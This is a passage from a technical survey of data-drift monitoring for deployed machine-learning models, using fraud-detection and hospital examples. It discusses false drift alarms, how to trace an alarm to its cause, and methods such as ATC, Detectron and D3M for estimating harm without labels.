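Feedzai addressed the problem with dataset B in a patent application. *Adaptive Threshold Estimation for Streaming Data* (Sampaio, Pinto and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of SPEAR that gradually reduces the weight of older signal values, so the threshold can adjust to the new level after a new model is deployed. It also describes a reference window built from the same hours on earlier days, which would help with daily cycles.

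One option in the application is a Tukey fence, which sets the threshold a certain distance above the middle half of past values. Unlike a fixed percentile, it does not force a set share of values above the threshold, so a quiet stream could have almost no alarms. These changes could reduce false alarms, but they do not provide a way to check an alarm once it has occurred.

TEDD ranks features by how much they help a model estimate the time of a payment. Pereira and colleagues tested it by adding artificial features that changed in known ways and checking whether TEDD ranked them first. TEDD reliably ranked them first for changes in the mean and the variance. This is a sound test of the ranking, but TEDD does not determine whether a particular alarm is true.

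*Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (Conde, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) came closer to dealing with false alarms. Its system takes many short stretches of data from a reference period of weeks or months and compares each feature's values in each stretch with its values over the whole period. These differences show how much the feature normally fluctuates, including from day to day. The p-value of a new difference is the share of earlier differences that were larger. A Holm-Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than the Bonferroni correction, accounts for the number of features.

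Their formula requires about 92,000 sampled moments to monitor 100 features with a 1% overall error rate. It is valid only if these moments are independent, but most overlap heavily. A three-month reference period contains only about 13 separate weeks, too few to show what a once-in-10,000 fluctuation looks like. The real false-alarm rate could therefore be well above 1%.

Conde and colleagues checked alarms against outside evidence instead of using a removal curve. One alarm at a merchant coincided with a spike in card registrations that the responsible team had not noticed, and the team's records later confirmed the spike. Another alarm came within days of a rise in missing billing ZIP codes, which the team had noticed only months later. The researchers also converted 10% of payment amounts in a public dataset from dollars to cents for a month, and the system responded soon after the error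 began. These cases show that the system can find real changes, but not how many of its other alarms were false.

Feedzai's *Publications* list, which runs to 2025, also includes *Data+Shift*, a visual tool for investigating shifts. No title on the list refers to a follow-up to the removal test or a repeat of the expert trial.

### Other methods that explain a shift

Most methods for explaining drift start from the assumption that the drift is real. *Model Based Explanations of Concept Drift* (2023) gives the example of a zoo that replaces its red foxes with grey ones. Once a detector has determined when the webcam pictures changed, a classifier learns to tell earlier pictures from later ones, and the user sees a typical picture of each kind. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a shift as a map that moves old records onto new ones. The simplest such map adds the difference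 between the two averages to every record:

T(x) = x + (μ_new − μ_old)

Two random samples from the same distribution almost always have slightly different averages, so this map "explains" chance differences as readily as real ones.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, have the same limitation. They always divide up the whole observed difference, including any part due to chance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses them to estimate how much each shifted feature changes the model's predictions. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) uses them to divide a change in the distribution of predictions among features or groups of records. Both can direct an analyst to the features that affect the model's output.

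*Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) separates features whose drift no other feature can explain from those that drift along with other features. If more payments arrive from Switzerland, for example, the share of payments in Swiss francs rises too, and an analyst needs to investigate only one of the two changes. This leaves fewer features to investigate after an alarm, but it does not test the alarm itself.

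*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a test, a method that gives each record its own p-value. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the records, trains a model on it to tell old from new, and applies the model to the records left out. A left-out record gets a low p-value if the model is unusually sure that the record does not belong to one of the two windows. The final p-value is the median over all rounds. Testing each model only on records it was not trained on avoids the memorising that can affect SAMM's ranking.

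A few low p-values do not confirm an alarm. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) restates that ordinary conformal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. About 50 of 1,000 unchanged payments would therefore have p-values below 0.05. The left-out records also come from the window that raised the alarm, so any chance surplus of unusual records in that window would also appear among them.

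The method also needs many affected records. In its hardest test, the change was that fish faced left in one window's pictures and right in the other's. The researchers used 500 pictures, 98 of them affected, because no method did better than guessing with smaller samples. A fraud attack that makes up 1% of payments would affect a much smaller share of the data than the roughly 20% in this test.

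A real shift can also be harmless. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared four later periods of fraud data with an earlier one. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, yet the study found no significant drop in performance. The earliest of the four periods contained 59,054 payments, enough for a test to flag very small changes. A classifier could probably tell such periods apart easily, and a removal curve could fall steeply, even if the fraud model made no more mistakes than before.

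## Tracing an alarm to its cause

Splitting windows and removing payments both reuse the data that raised the alarm. A team can also check other sources, such as release logs, records of changes to a database's fields and their formats, supplier notices, a calendar of sales and holidays, or figures on who uses the service.

### Causes that teams have found

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Three of the algorithms showed sudden changes even though the patients had not changed. Two stopped receiving scans, one because the text description attached to the scans had changed and the routing software no longer recognised them, and the other because a change in the technical architecture had cut the connection. For the third, the number of results that radiologists opened and rated jumped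 because a new user was rating the wrong ones.

A fourth algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed more and more often during 2024. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. When the team pooled them for its annual review, it found that many came from new CT scanners. The algorithm still worked on some scans from those machines, but failed on the large images and thin slices that they often produce. The team stopped sending it such images and continued to send the rest.

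Tracing a problem to its cause can take weeks. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. One team had spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in the system that loads source data. Another noticed only after a few months that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data. Only two of the seven sessions included teams that had a diagram of how data flowed through their systems.

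Logs are also incomplete. One participant told Leest and colleagues that their team tracks every version but does not automatically match versions to changes in the data. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) notes that teams often record monitoring decisions only in chats or personal notes. Finding nothing in the release log is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

### Investigating the fraud alarm

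Suppose the fraud team's PSI of 0.233 comes from Wednesday's 100,000 payments. The share of scores above 0.20 has risen from 5% to 15%. The sample is too large for chance to be a likely cause, so the team needs to find out what changed. It could proceed as follows:

1. Save both windows, the model version and the alarm settings. Before opening any logs, write down what a software fault, a supplier's change and a change in customers would each look like.
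2. For 1,000 payments, compare the shop's original message with the inputs the model received and the copy in the monitoring system.
3. Compute the share of high scores for every hour to find out when the shift began.
4. Split the payments by supplier, country, type of shop and app version.
5. Search the logs, notices and calendars for an event that could have affected those payments at that time.
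6. Undo the suspected change in a copy of the data, score the payments again and recompute the PSI.
7. If no fault turns up, compare the mix of customers with the reference window and correct for the difference.
8. Record the result, the hours spent and the causes ruled out.

Suppose the high scores began on Tuesday at 14:00. One supplier handles 30% of the payments, and 38% of its payments now score above 0.20, while the figure for all other payments is still 5%. The supplier had announced that it would use new codes for domestic payments from 14:00 that day. The model treats payments with these unfamiliar codes as foreign. When the team converts the new codes back to the old ones and scores the payments again, the PSI falls to 0.01.

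| Finding | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only the monitoring copy differs | The model received the right inputs | Whether anything else changed |
| All three copies agree | No later step altered the payments | Whether the shop's message was right |
| The shift began abruptly | When to search the logs | The cause, since attacks can also start abruptly |
| One supplier is affected | Where to look | Whether its data or its customers changed |
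| A notice matches the hour, supplier and field | A likely cause | Whether it explains the whole signal |
| Undoing the change lowers the PSI to 0.01 | The codes caused nearly all of the drift | Whether the model made more errors |

Undoing a change gives stronger evidence of the cause than removing the records behind an alarm, because the supplier's notice determines the correction and the team can't adjust it to clear the alarm. The team can also test the cause in reverse by putting the new codes into an ordinary day's payments, which should raise the PSI to about 0.23. If undoing the change had lowered the PSI only to 0.12, the team would have to look for a second cause.

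Confirming the cause of an alarm shows that the change is real, but not that it harms the model. If the new codes pushed 400 payments above the cut-off of 0.80, they changed 400 decisions, but some of those payments may be frauds that the model would otherwise have let through. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which six kinds of change to the internal representations of X-ray classifiers left the outputs unchanged, yet a monitor of those representations raised an alarm every time.

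Failing to find a cause also doesn't show that an alarm was false. Suppose an investigation finds a specific cause for 60% of real changes and, by coincidence, for 2% of chance alarms. Of the bank's 575 alarms, 80 were real. The investigation would leave 517 alarms unexplained, of which 32, or about 6%, would be real. If the fraud team is already 99% sure from its large sample that the data changed, an unsuccessful search lowers that to only 98%.

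### How Lumos corrects for a changed mix of users

Release logs don't record gradual changes in who uses a service. Pool, Beyrami and colleagues (2020), in *Lumos*, describe a tool that Microsoft built to find such changes behind alerts for Skype and Teams. It monitors service metrics, such as the share of dropped calls, and not the inputs of a model. It works as follows:

1. Collect calls from the day of the alert and from the same weekday in the previous four weeks.
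2. Test whether the metric differs significantly between the two periods.
3. Test whether the mix of users has changed, using characteristics such as country, device and type of network.
4. Train a model to estimate, from these characteristics, the probability that a call belongs to the day of the alert.
5. Group calls with similar probabilities and keep equally many from each period in every group.
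6. Repeat the test from step 2 on the matched calls. If the difference is no longer significant, attribute the alert to the changed mix. Otherwise, rank technical features by how much more common they have become among failed calls.

The fraud team could apply this method to the share of payments that the model holds. Suppose that share is 0.1% in established markets and 0.5% in a new one. If the new market grows from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall share rises from 0.14% to 0.22%. Matching restores the old mix and returns the overall share to 0.14%.

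Pool and colleagues report that over 90% of alerts for two Microsoft teams were false alarms. Over four months, their tool Lumos filtered out 89% to 98% of alerts, depending on the metric. Pool and colleagues estimate that this saved the two teams 65% and 95% of their investigation time, assuming that each investigation takes four hours and that engineers would have investigated only 25% of the alerts.

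The 90% figure depends on Lumos's own classifications, because Pool and colleagues count an alert as false if Lumos attributes it to the mix of users, seasonal effects or too few calls. They report no separate investigation of the rejected alerts. They did test Lumos on about 100 known incidents, and it passed all of them on for investigation, so the miss rate for incidents of this kind is probably below about 3%. But engineers already knew about these incidents from customer complaints, debugging or other monitors, so the incidents may have been easier to detect than most. Lumos and the anomaly detector that feeds it both missed a faulty device that affected only a small number of calls.

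Matching can also hide a real fault because it discards calls. Suppose the share of dropped calls rises from 1.00% to 1.12%, with 100,000 calls in each period. The p-value is 0.009. If matching keeps half the calls and the difference stays the same, the p-value rises to 0.06, so at the 5% level Lumos would attribute the increase to the users. Comparing the size of the difference before and after matching avoids this mistake.

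A fraud team should be careful about dismissing an alarm just because matching explains it. Microsoft's engineers have good reason to filter out alerts caused by a change in who makes calls, since they can't repair such a change. But a fraud model may make more errors in a new market, in which case the changed mix is a harmful covariate shift.

### Alerts on deployed models

Few studies measure how often alerts on live models are useful. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of those 78 include no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production.

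*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a system called GATE on data from Instagram, which Meta owns. The models predicted whether users would click on recommended posts or videos. Meta's earlier system had notified an engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a feature dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alerts that engineers silenced them.

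GATE summarises each feature's daily values with six statistics, such as their mean and the share that are not missing, and measures how far each statistic departs from its recent values. It then averages these departures within groups of correlated features, so that one fault affecting many similar features does not set off a separate alert for each. It raises an alert if the day differs too much from the most similar earlier days on which the model had no performance problem.

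The test used two datasets, each with about a month of data and more than 20,000 features. A day counted as a failure if the model's prediction error rose, its probabilities became poorly calibrated or the number of clicks fell by more than a set amount. An engineer checked by hand that these failures were real problems that needed fixing. The researchers repeated the test with three severity levels. They compared the methods' precision (the share of alerts that were correct) at settings that caught 90% of failures.

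| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a failure | 17–33% | 44–59% |
| Best method's precision relative to an earlier method | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |

The average improvement was 2.1 times. Since precision can't exceed 100%, the earlier method must have scored 34% or less on at least one severity level of the first dataset. Alerting every day would have scored between 17% and 33%. The improvement is large, but the first dataset had only about five failures at the highest severity level.

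GATE would be harder to use for fraud. It requires a record of which earlier days had performance problems, and a payment company learns about fraud much later than Instagram learns about clicks. If the fraud team treated all recent days as normal, GATE could learn to treat an unnoticed fault as normal too.

GATE also helped engineers who, after several days, still did not know why a model's performance had dropped. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic, but many features in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed the engineers to a bug affecting sound.

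Interviews suggest that Meta's problem with ignored alerts is common. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), machine-learning engineers mentioned false alerts more often than any other problem. One said that colleagues, particularly new ones, dreaded on-call shifts because of them. The interviewers warn that engineers who silence alerts can miss real drops in performance. An alert counts as false here if the model was still performing adequately, which engineers can't always know at the time. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) said that feedback always took at least two weeks.

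### Drift alarms in hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, analysed the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They chose several known events and tested whether the model's outputs had shifted:

| Event | Shift detected | Largest reported fall in AUROC |
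|---|---|---|
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | no | none reported |
| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | yes | 0.26, for nervous-system diseases |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | yes | 0.16, for digestive diseases |
| COVID-19, whole period | no | none reported |
| COVID-19, April 2020 | yes | none reported |

Doctors use troponin to detect heart damage, BNP to detect heart failure and D-dimer to help rule out blood clots. The troponin result shows that even a documented change in measurement may leave a model's outputs much the same, so finding such a change in a log does not prove that it caused the alarm. The choice of window also matters. In the COVID-19 results, a detector using 14-day windows found a shift that the overall comparison missed.

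Attributing the alarms to BNP and D-dimer depends on timing, but the article contradicts itself about the dates. One passage places the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, while another reverses the order. Anyone who relied on the wrong passage would attribute each alarm to the wrong test.

Attributing an alarm to the pandemic does not identify which change in the data triggered it. In the X-ray study by Kore and colleagues, COVID-19 brought a new pattern of lung findings while fewer patients came to hospital with other conditions, and the date of the alarm fits both changes. The study also tested artificial shifts in samples of 4,000 images. The most sensitive detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in patients aged 65 or over until it reached 30%. If an alarm coincides with a change among younger patients, a change among older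 patients may therefore have gone undetected.

Kore and colleagues conclude that no trustworthy automated method yet exists for finding the cause of drift. For some alarms, a person can find the cause by looking at the records. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, most of the scans the system flagged as unusual had image-quality problems, such as poor positioning. A fraud analyst rarely has such direct evidence, because a stolen card number looks the same as any other.

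### Expert judgement as a standard of truth

A team can measure how often investigators find a cause where there is none by mixing in decoys, which are days without an alarm presented as alarms. Suppose investigators find a cause for 70% of alarms and 40% of decoys. If they are as likely to find a cause for a false alarm as for a decoy, at least half of the alarms must be real. If exactly half were real, investigators would have to explain every real alarm to reach 70%, and if fewer were real, they could not reach it.

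The time a team spends searching also affects whether it finds a cause. Suppose each hour of work has a 10% chance of revealing the cause of a real change. Two hours would then reveal 19% of causes, and 16 hours would reveal 81%. Teams tend to spend more time on large alarms, so small ones are more likely to be recorded as "no cause found". Teams should therefore log how long they searched.

A second reviewer can show how consistent the verdicts are, but the raw rate of agreement is misleading when most alarms are false. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

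κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 15 of 100 alarms to be real and agree on 84 verdicts. If each had picked 15 alarms at random, they would have agreed on 74.5% of verdicts on average (0.15² + 0.85²). Kappa is therefore only 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Even perfect agreement would not prove them right, because they may rely on the same misleading evidence. For example, the data scientists in the SAMM trial could all see from the validation curve how high the signal had been.

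Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as correct. In the focus groups of Leest and colleagues, data scientists accepted predictions that matched the expected frequency in the population, while business staff wanted a certain number of actions. If a fraud model holds twice as many payments during a real attack, a data scientist may think it responded correctly while a manager thinks it failed. Reviewers need to agree on what counts as correct before they compare their judgments.

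Many alarms are never judged real or false. Suppose the bank investigates only the 75 strongest of its 575 alarms and finds that 60 are real. This 80% rate is a poor guide to the other 500, which are weaker. If the bank also investigates a random 50 of those and finds two real changes, it can estimate that the 500 contain about 20. That makes about 80 real alarms out of 575, or 14%. The estimate is rough, since two out of 50 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 real changes among the 500.

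### Using resolved alarms as a test set

A log of resolved alarms can help a team choose its next detector. For each alarm, the team keeps both data windows, the cause, the evidence for it and any labels that arrive later. It then runs a candidate detector on the stored data and counts how many real changes the detector finds and how many false alarms it repeats. The team should set thresholds on older cases and test on newer ones, since a detector tested on the cases used to tune it would look better than it is.

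Large changes are overrepresented in such a log because people are more likely to notice, investigate and explain them. Suppose 50 large and 150 small changes occur in a year, and the log records 45 of the large ones but only 15 of the small ones. A detector that catches 95% of large changes and 30% of small ones will find 79% of the changes in the log, but only 46% of all changes.

The log is also biased towards the detector that produced it. If a new detector finds a change that the old one missed, the log has no record of that change, so the team may count the alarm as false.

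Reports from users can reveal some changes the detector missed. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), the US nonprofit ECRI has extended its reporting network for medical-device problems to AI and has begun to receive reports. But *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that such reports are probably not enough, because people report few problems with medical devices. It suggests that radiologists also check a random sample of the X-rays that an AI system classified as normal.

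Each month, a fraud team can investigate a few randomly chosen days that had no alarm. It can also add small faults to stored data, such as blank country codes in 1% of payments, and test whether the detector finds them. Artificial faults cover only the problems the team has thought of, but the team knows exactly how large each fault is and when it started, which it rarely knows for real incidents.

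## Estimating without labels whether a shift harms the model

The fraud team now knows that a supplier's new codes caused its alarm, but not whether the codes also cause the model to make more mistakes. The labels needed to find out may take four months to arrive. Several methods can estimate any harm sooner, each by replacing the missing labels with an assumption about what the shift has left unchanged.

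### The rule for data with labels

Harm, as defined earlier, means that the model's error exceeds its error on the source data (the labelled test records) by more than a tolerance ε. Live data may keep changing, so there may be no single new error rate to compare. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also define harm by a running average:

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t > R_S + ε

where Rᵢ is the expected error on the i-th new record and R_S the expected error on the source data. Averaging over a long period makes late harm slow to show. Suppose the error rate stays at 0.12% for 90 days and then doubles. With a tolerance of 0.04 percentage points, the running average crosses the limit only 45 days later. A team that is checking a drift alarm should therefore start the average where the shift seems to begin.

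Nobody knows either error rate exactly, so the rule compares bounds:

1. From the labelled source data, compute U, an upper bound on the source error.
2. After each new label, update L, an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error in production.
3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error rates, however long the monitoring lasts.

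The choice of bound matters a lot when errors are rare. With 100,000 labelled payments and an error rate of 0.12%, Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how much the errors vary, gives a 97.5% upper bound of 0.55%. The error rate would have to rise almost fivefold before the rule could raise an alarm. A bound that uses the observed variance is about 0.16%. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas also detected harmful shifts earlier with bounds that use the variance.

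Researchers tested the rule on a network that reads handwritten digits, after blurring the images, drawing zigzags over them or moving the digits sideways. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the network's performance, although it arguably looks like the mildest of the three changes. An analyst who judges changed records harmless by looking at them may therefore be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

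Confidence-based performance estimation uses a calibrated model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy without labels. A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. If a calibrated model makes four predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95, the average is 0.8125, so about 81% of such predictions should be correct.

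Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Letting the payment through is a mistake with probability p, and holding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Therefore

expected errors = Σ p (payments let through) + Σ (1 − p) (payments held)

The fraud team can't put its raw scores into this formula. If the reference scores behind its PSI of 0.233 were probabilities, they would imply at least 1,750 frauds among 100,000 payments, but a normal day has about 200. Scores can become this inflated when engineers balance the training data by removing most legitimate payments. The team first has to recalibrate its scores, for instance by replacing each one with the share of fraud among labelled payments that had similar scores.

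Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a different use of confidence, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). With the fraud team's figures, it works as follows:

1. Take 100,000 labelled payments on which the model made 120 mistakes.
2. Sort them by the model's confidence in its decision, and set a threshold so that exactly 120 payments fall below it.
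3. Count the new payments that fall below the same threshold. If 190 of the next 100,000 do, the estimated error rate is 0.19%, which is more than the tolerated 0.16%.

Perhaps only 50 of the 120 payments below the threshold are mistakes. The model would then have been right about the other 70 and wrong about 70 payments above the threshold, so the total would still be 120 mistakes. ATC remains accurate as long as these two groups of 70 stay equal in size. This isn't guaranteed, but across a range of image and language benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

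Both methods fail when the model's confidence no longer matches how often it is right. In the earlier example of concept shift, thieves switched to small supermarket payments, and one in fifty of these became fraudulent. If the model lets through 5,000 of them a day, it makes 100 more mistakes, and the true error rate rises from 0.12% to 0.22%. Both estimates stay at 0.12% because the model still gives these payments a very low probability of fraud.

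A pure covariate shift can also break calibration. For example, the payments with a recalibrated fraud probability of 10% might be an equal mix of two kinds, one with 5% fraud and the other with 15%. The stated 10% is then right on average. If the riskier kind grows to 80% of these payments, 13% of them are fraudulent, but the stated probability is still 10%.

ATC can also overestimate the error rate. If a new market brings 200 payments that the model classifies correctly but with low confidence, ATC counts all 200 as errors, and its estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.32%.

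Such failures are common. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks calibrated on one set of data are rarely calibrated on data from a new source. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan cite a large comparison in which every method of estimating uncertainty got worse as the covariate shift grew. Teams most need the estimates after the largest shifts, so they are least reliable when they matter most.

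### Training a second model to predict errors

An error estimator is a second model that uses labelled data to learn where the main model tends to go wrong. This can be easier than the main model's task. For example, the main model may predict house prices badly in one district because it has seen few sales there, while the error estimator only has to learn that errors in that district are large.

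Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, combine an error estimator with the rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Putting the predicted errors straight into the rule works poorly, because the estimator is usually bad at predicting how large an error is. They use it only to separate high errors from low ones:

1. Set aside labelled records that played no part in training the main model, and train the error estimator on half of them.
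2. On the other half, choose one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error. A record has a high error if its true error exceeds the first cut-off. The estimator flags it if its predicted error exceeds the second.
3. Try many pairs of cut-offs. Keep those for which fewer than 20% of flags are false, and among these pick the pair that flags the largest share of high-error records.
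4. Run the estimator on every new record and track the share that it flags.
5. Subtract the share of records that received a false flag in the labelled data, and a margin for sampling error. This gives a lower bound on the share of new records with a high error.
6. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-error records in the source data, plus the tolerance.

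Suppose 10% of the source records have a high error. The estimator flags 8% of all source records, 6.5% correctly and 1.5% falsely. In production it flags 14% of the records. If we ignore the margins and the tolerance, at least 14 − 1.5 = 12.5% of the new records have a high error. This is more than the original 10%, so the system raises an alarm.

The reasoning behind step 5 is

P(high) ≥ P(flag, high) = P(flag) − P(flag, low) ≥ P(flag) − P₀(flag, low)

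where "high" and "low" refer to the true error and P₀ to the source data. The first inequality leaves out the high-error records that the estimator misses. The second is an assumption: averaged over the time since deployment, false flags are no more common than they were in the source data. The guarantee against false alarms depends on it.

Checking this assumption requires labels for the flagged records. The flagged share might have risen to 14% because of a new type of record that resembles difficult cases but that the main model handles well. Correct flags would then still make up 6.5% of records, and false flags 7.5%. The estimator would give the same output as if the assumption held.

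Amoukou and colleagues had the labels for their test data, so they could check the assumption. It held in about half of the shifts. In the rest, the rate of false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point. That is a small problem if 10% of records have a high error, but for the fraud team one percentage point is eight times the model's entire error rate.

The test is also rather insensitive, because its lower bound leaves out the high errors that the estimator misses, while the source figure includes them. In the example, the flagged share has to exceed 11.5% to cause an alarm. A second version compares the lower bound only with the share of source records that had both a high error and a flag, 6.5% in the example, so it raises an alarm once the flagged share exceeds 8%. Its guarantee is narrower, because it can raise an alarm when high errors that the estimator catches become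 more common and those it misses become rarer, even if the total has not changed.

The published results mainly concern this second version. Power is the share of harmful shifts that raise an alarm, and the false-discovery proportion is the share of alarms that are false:

| Shifts | Quantity tracked | Power | False-discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Share of high errors | 0.83 | 0.11 |
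| Synthetic | Average predicted error | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| US census data | Share of high errors | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| US census data | Average predicted error | 0.01 | 0.19 |

For the synthetic shifts, Amoukou and colleagues used data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. Before training, they removed most records on one side of a feature's range, for example 80% of those above the median, then gradually brought them back in production. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, yet about eight in nine alarms were correct.

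In the first row, however, a shift counts as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm when run on the true errors. Harm here means more high-error records, not a higher average error. That definition makes 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts harmful, while a test of the average true error found only 1,218, so a fraud team that cares about its average error can't rely on the 0.83.

The census test is closer to real use. Each model was trained on one US state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested on the other states and on later years. A shift counted as harmful if it raised the model's error at all. Almost every alarm was correct, but more than half of the harmful shifts raised no alarm. If half of all shifts are harmful, about a third of those that raise no alarm are harmful.

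### Making models disagree

Two models can fit the old data equally well and still differ on new data. Suppose nearly all large night-time purchases last year were made with newly issued cards, and many were fraudulent. One model learns that large purchases at night are risky, another that large purchases with new cards are. In December, long-standing customers start making large purchases late at night, and the two models disagree about them. The old labels were not enough to determine which rule was right, so the deployed model may have learned the wrong one. If every model that fits the old data gives the same answers on the new data, the old labels are enough to determine the right answers, as long as the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

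Ginsberg and colleagues turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model f. Reward it for correct answers on the old training data and for contradicting f on a batch of new records.
2. Train further classifiers to contradict f on the records where the earlier ones still agree with it.
3. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one classifier contradicts f.
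4. Do the same with a batch of old records that f has not seen.
5. Raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new batch.

Each classifier g minimises, up to a constant factor,

Σ_old ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ_new ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)), with λ = 1 / (M + 1)

where M is the number of new records, ℓ penalises wrong answers on old records, and ℓ̃ penalises agreement with f on new ones. If each correct old answer is worth one point, contradicting f on all M new records is worth M / (M + 1) points, slightly less than one. The classifier therefore has no reason to give up a single correct old answer in order to contradict f.

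Detectron has to train new classifiers for every batch and needs permanent access to the training data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M. It has three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer outputs a range of plausible results for each record instead of a single one.
2. Draw a set of old records that the network has not seen. Generate 5,000 alternative series of predictions for it, and note the largest share of predictions in any series that differ from the network's main predictions. Repeat this 1,000 times with different sets.
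3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of new records. Raise an alarm if it lies among the highest 5% or 10% of the old values.

D3M draws the alternative predictions from the network's probabilities, so they mostly differ from the main predictions where confidence is low. This makes D3M somewhat like a confidence-based method, and it will probably miss mistakes that the network makes with high confidence.

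The main test used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. When it was trained on data up to mid-2017, its performance hardly fell between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than competing methods. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then received more and more patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M detected the shift, but so did every other method, including tests that only compare distributions. The evidence that D3M can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones therefore comes from the first test, where the changes were mild.

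Nguyen and colleagues also compared methods on three shifts known to be harmful: heart patients from other hospitals, a new collection of everyday photographs, and tissue images from another hospital. With 50 new records and an intended false-alarm rate of 10%, the methods detected the shift in this share of trials:

| | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
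| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The new photographs closely resemble the old ones, and the ordinary classifier test could not tell them apart. Both disagreement methods usually detected the shift, which is the best evidence that they respond to something other than the size of a shift. On the heart-patient data, the ordinary test did better than either.

D3M's figures are probably optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts. A team can't do that for a shift it has not yet seen. They also counted only runs that kept false alarms on unchanged data below 10%, which a fraud team could do too. Even so, D3M's detection rate for the heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

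The theory behind D3M also has a gap. One lemma is meant to show that a large rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, and that disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + e). The term e is the error allowed on the old data, and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two given models is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and the second assumption can never hold once the inputs have shifted. D3M's guarantee against false alarms therefore covers shifts that cause no extra disagreement, which are not the same as shifts that cause no extra error.

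Amoukou and colleagues describe a case where disagreement is high although the deployed model's error is zero. The inputs move into a region that the old data did not cover, but the deployed model is still correct there. Another model can fit all the old data and contradict the deployed one throughout that region.

Their experiment with Detectron is less convincing than this example. On health-survey data with 8,593 new records, Detectron had a power of 0.98 and a false-discovery proportion of 0.60, while their own error estimator had 0.74 and 0.04. About 40% of the shifts in these data appear to have been harmful, so a detector that always raises an alarm would also have a false-discovery proportion of 0.60. Detectron also raised alarms in 1,493 of 1,700 trials with 1,000 records that were run before any shift had begun. Benign shifts can't explain those alarms, so Detectron may have been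 set up incorrectly for this comparison.

### Copying the model, and the trouble with trees

Another method needs fewer resources and tracks how well a second model imitates the first. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a "student" model on the predictions of the deployed "teacher" model instead of on the true labels. Both models then run on the new data, and a standard detector, the Page-Hinkley test, raises an alarm when their predictions start to differ more often than before.

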